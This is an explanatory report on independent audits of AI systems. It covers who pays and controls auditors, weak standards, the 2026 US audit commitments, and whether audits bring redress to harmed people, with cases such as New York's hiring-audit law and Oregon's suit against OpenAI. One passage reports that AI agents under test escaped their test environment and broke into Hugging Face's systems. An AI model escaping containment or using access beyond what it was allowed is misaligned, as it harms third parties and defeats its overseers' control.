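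Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half the plants, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and their plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of payment alone is unclear, and factory pollution is easier to measure than a chatbot's behavior. Still, it is strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit doesn't choose and pay them.

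AI companies still choose who audits them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work inside the developer. Accenture also sells services that use Anthropic's models. Readers of an audit need to know about this sort of relationship, even though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

The scope of an audit can matter as much as the payment, because even an honest investigator can't say much about what lies outside it. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved,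 and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Companies that audit themselves control the whole audit. In 2023 the US government obtained voluntary promises from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other developers to test their models before release. Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed ten self-audits and found that they neglected ordinary uses, such as education, creative work and public policy, and relied on generative models to estimate the effects on people. This method is quick and cheap, but it can't provide reports from real people, such as a pupil who gave up a subject because of a chatbot's feedback.

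### Who decides what the public can read

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had privately asked for significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having the company's employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

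Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises the same investigation. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended its cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, since these companies compete over training methods worth billions. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can also show how risky a model is. If the company makes the final decision on cuts, readers can't tell whether a cut protects a secret or hides a problem. An independent arbitrator could decide disputed cuts. Otherwise, the auditor could publish the questions, the access it received and the number of passages the company removed.

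Who counts as independent is also a political question in the United States. An evaluator can take no money from AI companies and still depend on someone with an interest in the result. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. Staff of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

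### When a standard is too easy to meet

Jin and colleagues use the DNA software described earlier to show how a common standard can fail to solve these problems, even though it tells every auditor what to check. The software estimates how strongly a sample from a crime scene points to a suspect, and its reliability depends partly on how many people's DNA is in the sample. A laboratory's audit is supposed to establish which kinds of samples the software works well enough on.

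In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. If an audit sets no limits based on the errors it finds, the defendant cannot make that argument. A weak standard can therefore be worse for a defendant than no standard, because the laboratory can still tell the court that it followed the official one, and in another case a judge counted compliance in favour of admitting the evidence.

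Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the standard's wording. It tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing, and leaves important terms undefined. The five audit reports also omitted details outsiders would need to verify their claims. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard name who must do what, set a minimum amount of testing and spell out the steps between a test result and a restriction on use. They also want people other than the standard's users to help write it. Laboratories naturally prefer flexible rules, while a defence lawyer would ask for a limit she can cite in court.

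The study covers one standard and five public reports, so it doesn't show how often standards fail. But it gives readers a simple way to check any new standard, by asking whether an auditor could follow every instruction and still leave out the tests that would protect people.

### What six US companies have promised

The US commitments for 31 December don't pass that check. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that provides for outside audits. It set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. By 31 December each company is to:

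- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The promises are voluntary. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. None of the listed commitments mentions publishing the results.

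The auditor is to "monitor model safety". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the most specific description of the controls, which should monitor models' "alignment" in critical areas so that models don't get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN adds that the timetable will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity.

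All of these concern the public in one sense, because a model that breaks into a hospital's computers or helps someone make a pathogen could hurt many people. The Hugging Face break-in shows that the first danger is real. But the commitments don't require an auditor to look for the harms that people are already suing over. SpaceX's auditor could do everything on the list without examining any of Grok's fake images or the air around the Memphis turbines. OpenAI's could do the same without checking whether parents receive alerts when a child talks about suicide. "Model safety" is vague enough that a company could include such questions or leave them out.

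Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but the objection is sound. Under the current accord, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and announce a favourable result. Desai suggests that auditors disclose their commercial ties before they start, and that every report state what it left out. That would at least let a parent or a tenants' group see whether the auditors had looked for harm to people like them.

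## Do audits bring change or redress to the people harmed?

Audits of AI systems have brought much publicity and improved some products, but they have rarely helped the people already harmed. A study of what followed 1,060 AI incidents found compensation in 6 percent of them. New York City has required employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but only 18 of the 391 employers that outsiders checked had posted one. In November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, citing outside tests of ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether any of the money would go to injured teenagers.

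### Four things that can follow an audit

Suppose a tenants' group shows that a benefit office's chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline. Each possible result helps different people:

| Outcome | In this case | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A newspaper reports the error | Tenants who read the story and check their letters |
| A changed product | The office corrects the chatbot | Tenants who ask from then on |
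| A penalty | A regulator fines the office or its supplier | Usually the government that collects the fine |
| Redress | The office reopens late appeals and pays the benefit | Tenants who already lost money |

Theories of accountability tend to leave out redress for the people harmed. In Kun's model, a sanction should lead the developer to update the system. Kun sees punishment as a means to better behaviour in future, which is the purpose of the process. A developer could complete every step of that model without paying the people harmed anything.

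### What followed 1,060 incidents

The broadest evidence comes from Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?* They took every complete entry that a volunteer-run collection of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository, had received before December 2024. They read 200 cases closely to list the kinds of response, then had a language model look for each kind in all 1,060. One incident can involve several:

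| Type of response | Share of incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 25% | Removal of content or product recalls (11%), penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 20% | Design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), ending a product or feature (4%) |

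Some of these labels sound more favorable than the responses they cover. "Acknowledgment" includes denials, such as Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. "Remedy" includes fines and deleted content, so the 25 percent doesn't measure how often harmed people received something. The closest measure is the 6 percent for compensation, or 65 incidents. AI companies issued statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53.

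Penalties and compensation also come from different sources. Regulators and other government bodies helped impose penalties in 9.5 percent of incidents but were involved in compensation in only 1.2 percent. Xiao and colleagues found that regulators' cases were far more likely than private ones to lead to concrete consequences. Regulators are therefore often better placed to win a case than the people who need compensation.

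The percentages are rough because the language model agreed with human coders on 87 percent of judgments about which actions had occurred, and errors matter more when an outcome is rare. If the model missed 13 percent of the real cases of compensation and wrongly found compensation in 3 percent of the other incidents, the correction for imperfect scorers described earlier would put the true share of incidents with compensation just under 4 percent. If it missed the same proportion but produced no false positives, the true share would be 7 percent, so compensation is rare in both cases.

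The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The repository draws mainly on news reports, and harms that reach the news are probably more likely to get a response. On the other hand, the study may miss some redress because companies can settle privately and courts are slow. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI appears in the study as a legal action, but the companies didn't agree to settle until January 2026, more than a year after the data ended.

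The study also covers AI of all kinds, from face recognition to self-driving cars, and describes what happened after incidents, not after audits. Auditors and oversight boards took part in investigations in only 0.8 percent of the cases, the media in 7.3 percent, and government bodies in 20.8 percent. The study shows how rarely harmed people get compensation, but not whether an audit makes compensation more likely.

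### Companies that an audit named, and companies that it did not

The best-known attempt to measure an audit's effect dates from before generative AI. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a photographed face was a man's or a woman's. It did worst on women with darker skin. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

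| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not named in the first audit) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named in the first audit) | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three publicly named companies had released new versions within seven months, and all three did better than the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos. This is fairly good evidence that public naming made companies act. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so they couldn't compare how much each group had improved. The named companies might have been improving faster anyway. Those companies also knew what sort of photographs the auditors used, and may have improved more on those than on others.

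These companies changed their products, but the audit brought no redress to anyone whom face analysis had already harmed. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face-recognition match, and he received $300,000 from the city in 2024 through a lawsuit.

### Why a change after an audit may have another cause

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake Friend*, a test of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. In OpenAI's own tests, bad responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm became much rarer that month, and rarer again in October. The timing alone does not show that the audit caused the improvement.

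But OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, in the same week as *Fake Friend*. Developers spend months training and testing a model, so the report can't have caused most of the first fall. It is more likely to have caused the October improvement, because OpenAI had had time to react. But by then Adam Raine's parents had sued the company over their son's death, and it was also facing pressure from politicians and the press. An outsider can't separate these influences. Internal messages that gave the reason for each change would help.

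Dates can sometimes show that an audit didn't cause a change. X restricted Grok's image editing on 8 and 14 January 2026, before the two largest counts of sexualised images appeared, so those counts can't have prompted the restrictions. New York City's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after The Markup showed that it gave illegal advice. A mayor who had just taken office then said he would close it, so the change of government explains his decision at least as well as the audit does.

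Simple before-and-after comparisons can also miss audits that work. Kun cites the political scientist Mark Bovens, who observed that people who expect criticism often change course before it arrives. A company that fixes a chatbot because it expects an audit will look as if it never had a problem. According to Verma and colleagues, companies rarely share internal audit results with outsiders, so the public can't see which faults those audits led them to fix.

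A better test would resemble the pollution experiment in Gujarat, which assigned auditors to factories at random. An auditor could test 40 companies' chatbots on the same questions, tell every company its results privately, and publish the results for a randomly chosen half. Six months later, the auditor would test all 40 again. If the companies whose results were published had improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. The auditor would need to disclose dangerous faults sooner, because users shouldn't have to wait six months to hear about them.

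### New York City's law and "null compliance"

If publicity alone is unreliable, a government can make audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps an employer choose whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias within the previous year;
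- publish a summary of the results;
- tell applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no threshold for passing, and Xiao and colleagues point out that an employer who finds a large gap doesn't have to correct it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

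In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how employers responded. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have decided that their tool didn't "substantially" help, since the law leaves that judgment largely to the employer. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer publishes nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it is obeying the law, exempt from it or ignoring it. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a published gap between groups could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

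The city was doing little to check whether companies were complying with the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, reported on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so the low number is unsurprising. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of their test calls never reached the right agency. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

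The law was still in force in autumn 2026, when Facchini used it to ask how long an audit of a language model stays accurate. If enforcement has improved since the Comptroller's report, there should be more fines and more published audits.

New York's law also makes audit washing easy. An employer can publish a good average that hides bad results for particular jobs, a pattern that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics. An applicant who reads "independent bias audit" on a careers page may reasonably assume that somebody checked the tool for her type of job and that a bad result would have stopped its use, but the law requires neither. To prevent this, the law would have to require results for each type of job, limit the gaps between groups and specify what an employer must do when a tool exceeds that limit. It would also have to require a public list of employers that use such tools,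 so that people could tell whether an employer with no published audit was breaking the law or didn't use one of these tools.

### From a persona test to Oregon's lawsuit

Outside tests can matter more when a government already has a law to enforce. On 17 November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacked adequate safeguards. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" that found that ChatGPT exposed children to harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide.

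The Center for Countering Digital Hate says its research is helping the case. *Fake Friend* covers exactly those subjects, but the state's announcement refers to studies without naming them. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work*, reports that the complaint does cite Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT's age detection.

Oregon's lawsuit therefore shares the weaknesses of the tests whose findings it uses. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports the state's allegation that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI blamed a similar result in Common Sense Media's test on newly linked accounts, and its lawyers will presumably make the same argument in court.

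A lawsuit can also settle such arguments better than more testing could, because a court can order OpenAI to produce its records of when it sent alerts and why. The Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, something no persona test could show.

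Florida had sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed separately. The main allegation, as in Oregon, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The eight states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

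OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep improving them. It wants rules that apply to the whole industry, not just one company.

### Who would receive the money?

Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion in damages, further civil penalties for each wilful violation and a court order for stronger safeguards. Accounts differ on who would receive the damages. OPB writes that the suit seeks to compensate Oregonians. Megaw writes that the state says it has suffered financial harm and expects more costs from dealing with the problem, which would suggest that the damages would go to the state. The civil penalties would normally go to the state too.

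Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, told OPB that no specific incident in the state had led to the suit, so the case has no named family for whom a court could set an amount. Megaw estimates that ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in Oregon. If 500,000 users shared the $2.035 billion equally, each would receive about $4,000. Most would receive money for an injury they never had, and the amount would be far too little for a family whose child had died.

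Oregon could instead spend the money on crisis services for teenagers. That might do the public a lot of good, but it would not provide redress to particular people.

Florida's suit has the same difficulty. PPC Land (2026) reports that it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits. The state also filed a motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and the court had yet to decide on it. If Florida wins that motion, OpenAI might have to change its conduct long before any payment.

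Consumer protection suits appeal to states partly because they have worked before. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the October cases to the litigation that won $942 million from Meta. A state has to prove that a company misled the public, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused one person's death. Families who have brought their own suits against OpenAI face that harder task, but they would receive any damages they win.

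### Do audits put the work on the wrong people?

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argued in 2023 that governments were relying too much on audits. One reason it gave was that when underfunded charities or harmed communities have to do the testing, the burden of accountability falls on those with the fewest resources, while the company that built the product does nothing until someone finds a problem. Asking affected people to take part can add to that burden without giving them control.

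The institute also thinks audits can strengthen the largest companies. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have built their own auditing tools and support voluntary frameworks with little or no enforcement. A company can treat an audit as a routine business expense and use the result as proof of good conduct. When a law doesn't define the harm, the auditor or the company can choose to examine the issues that least threaten the company. Measuring a system may also draw attention away from whether anyone should be allowed to sell it.

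New York's experience supports much of this, and so does the effort that went into the tests behind the Oregon case. Common Sense Media's testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts to learn things that OpenAI could have found in its own records.

But somebody had to gather that evidence, and no one else was doing it in public. The AI Now Institute grants that audits by outsiders, including *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's work on risk scores, were "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy around AI-related harms". It mainly objects to audits that replace firm rules, and outside evidence often makes a rule enforceable. Oregon already had a law against misleading consumers but needed proof that ChatGPT's protections didn't work as advertised.

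The institute contrasts broad audits with narrow inspections by regulators, such as the inspection of the hotel-booking site Trivago. Australia's competition regulator had experts examine how the site chose which offers to highlight, and showed that it often promoted a more expensive room over a cheaper one at the same hotel. This was also an audit of an algorithm, but it applied a clear legal standard that a court could enforce. In 2022 the court fined Trivago A$44.7 million. Customers had overpaid by roughly A$38 million, and the fine went to the government.

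For some products, a ban is better than an audit. Regulators don't need to measure how often a nudification app produces fake nudes before banning it, and the EU has now banned such apps. A general chatbot is different because most of its uses are harmless and the dangerous ones are hard to find without testing.

### What redress would take

To compensate someone, a court or company has to know who was harmed, what they lost and what caused the loss. This was simple in a case against Air Canada, whose website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow that, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, his loss was the difference between two fares, and the tribunal handles small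 claims that people can bring without a lawyer.

Large-scale redress usually depends on the organisation's own records. Australia's government repaid more than A$700 million to welfare recipients after its automated "Robodebt" scheme billed hundreds of thousands of them for debts they didn't owe. It could find these people because it had a file on every debt.

A benefit office with a chatbot could do something similar. Once an audit had confirmed that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline, the office could search its logs to find when this happened and compare the dates with appeals it had rejected as late. It could then offer in writing to reopen those tenants' cases, including those of tenants who had used the chatbot without logging in. Some people who never saw the wrong answer would also get a second chance, but that would be little work for the office compared with making every tenant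 prove what answer she got from a chatbot months ago.
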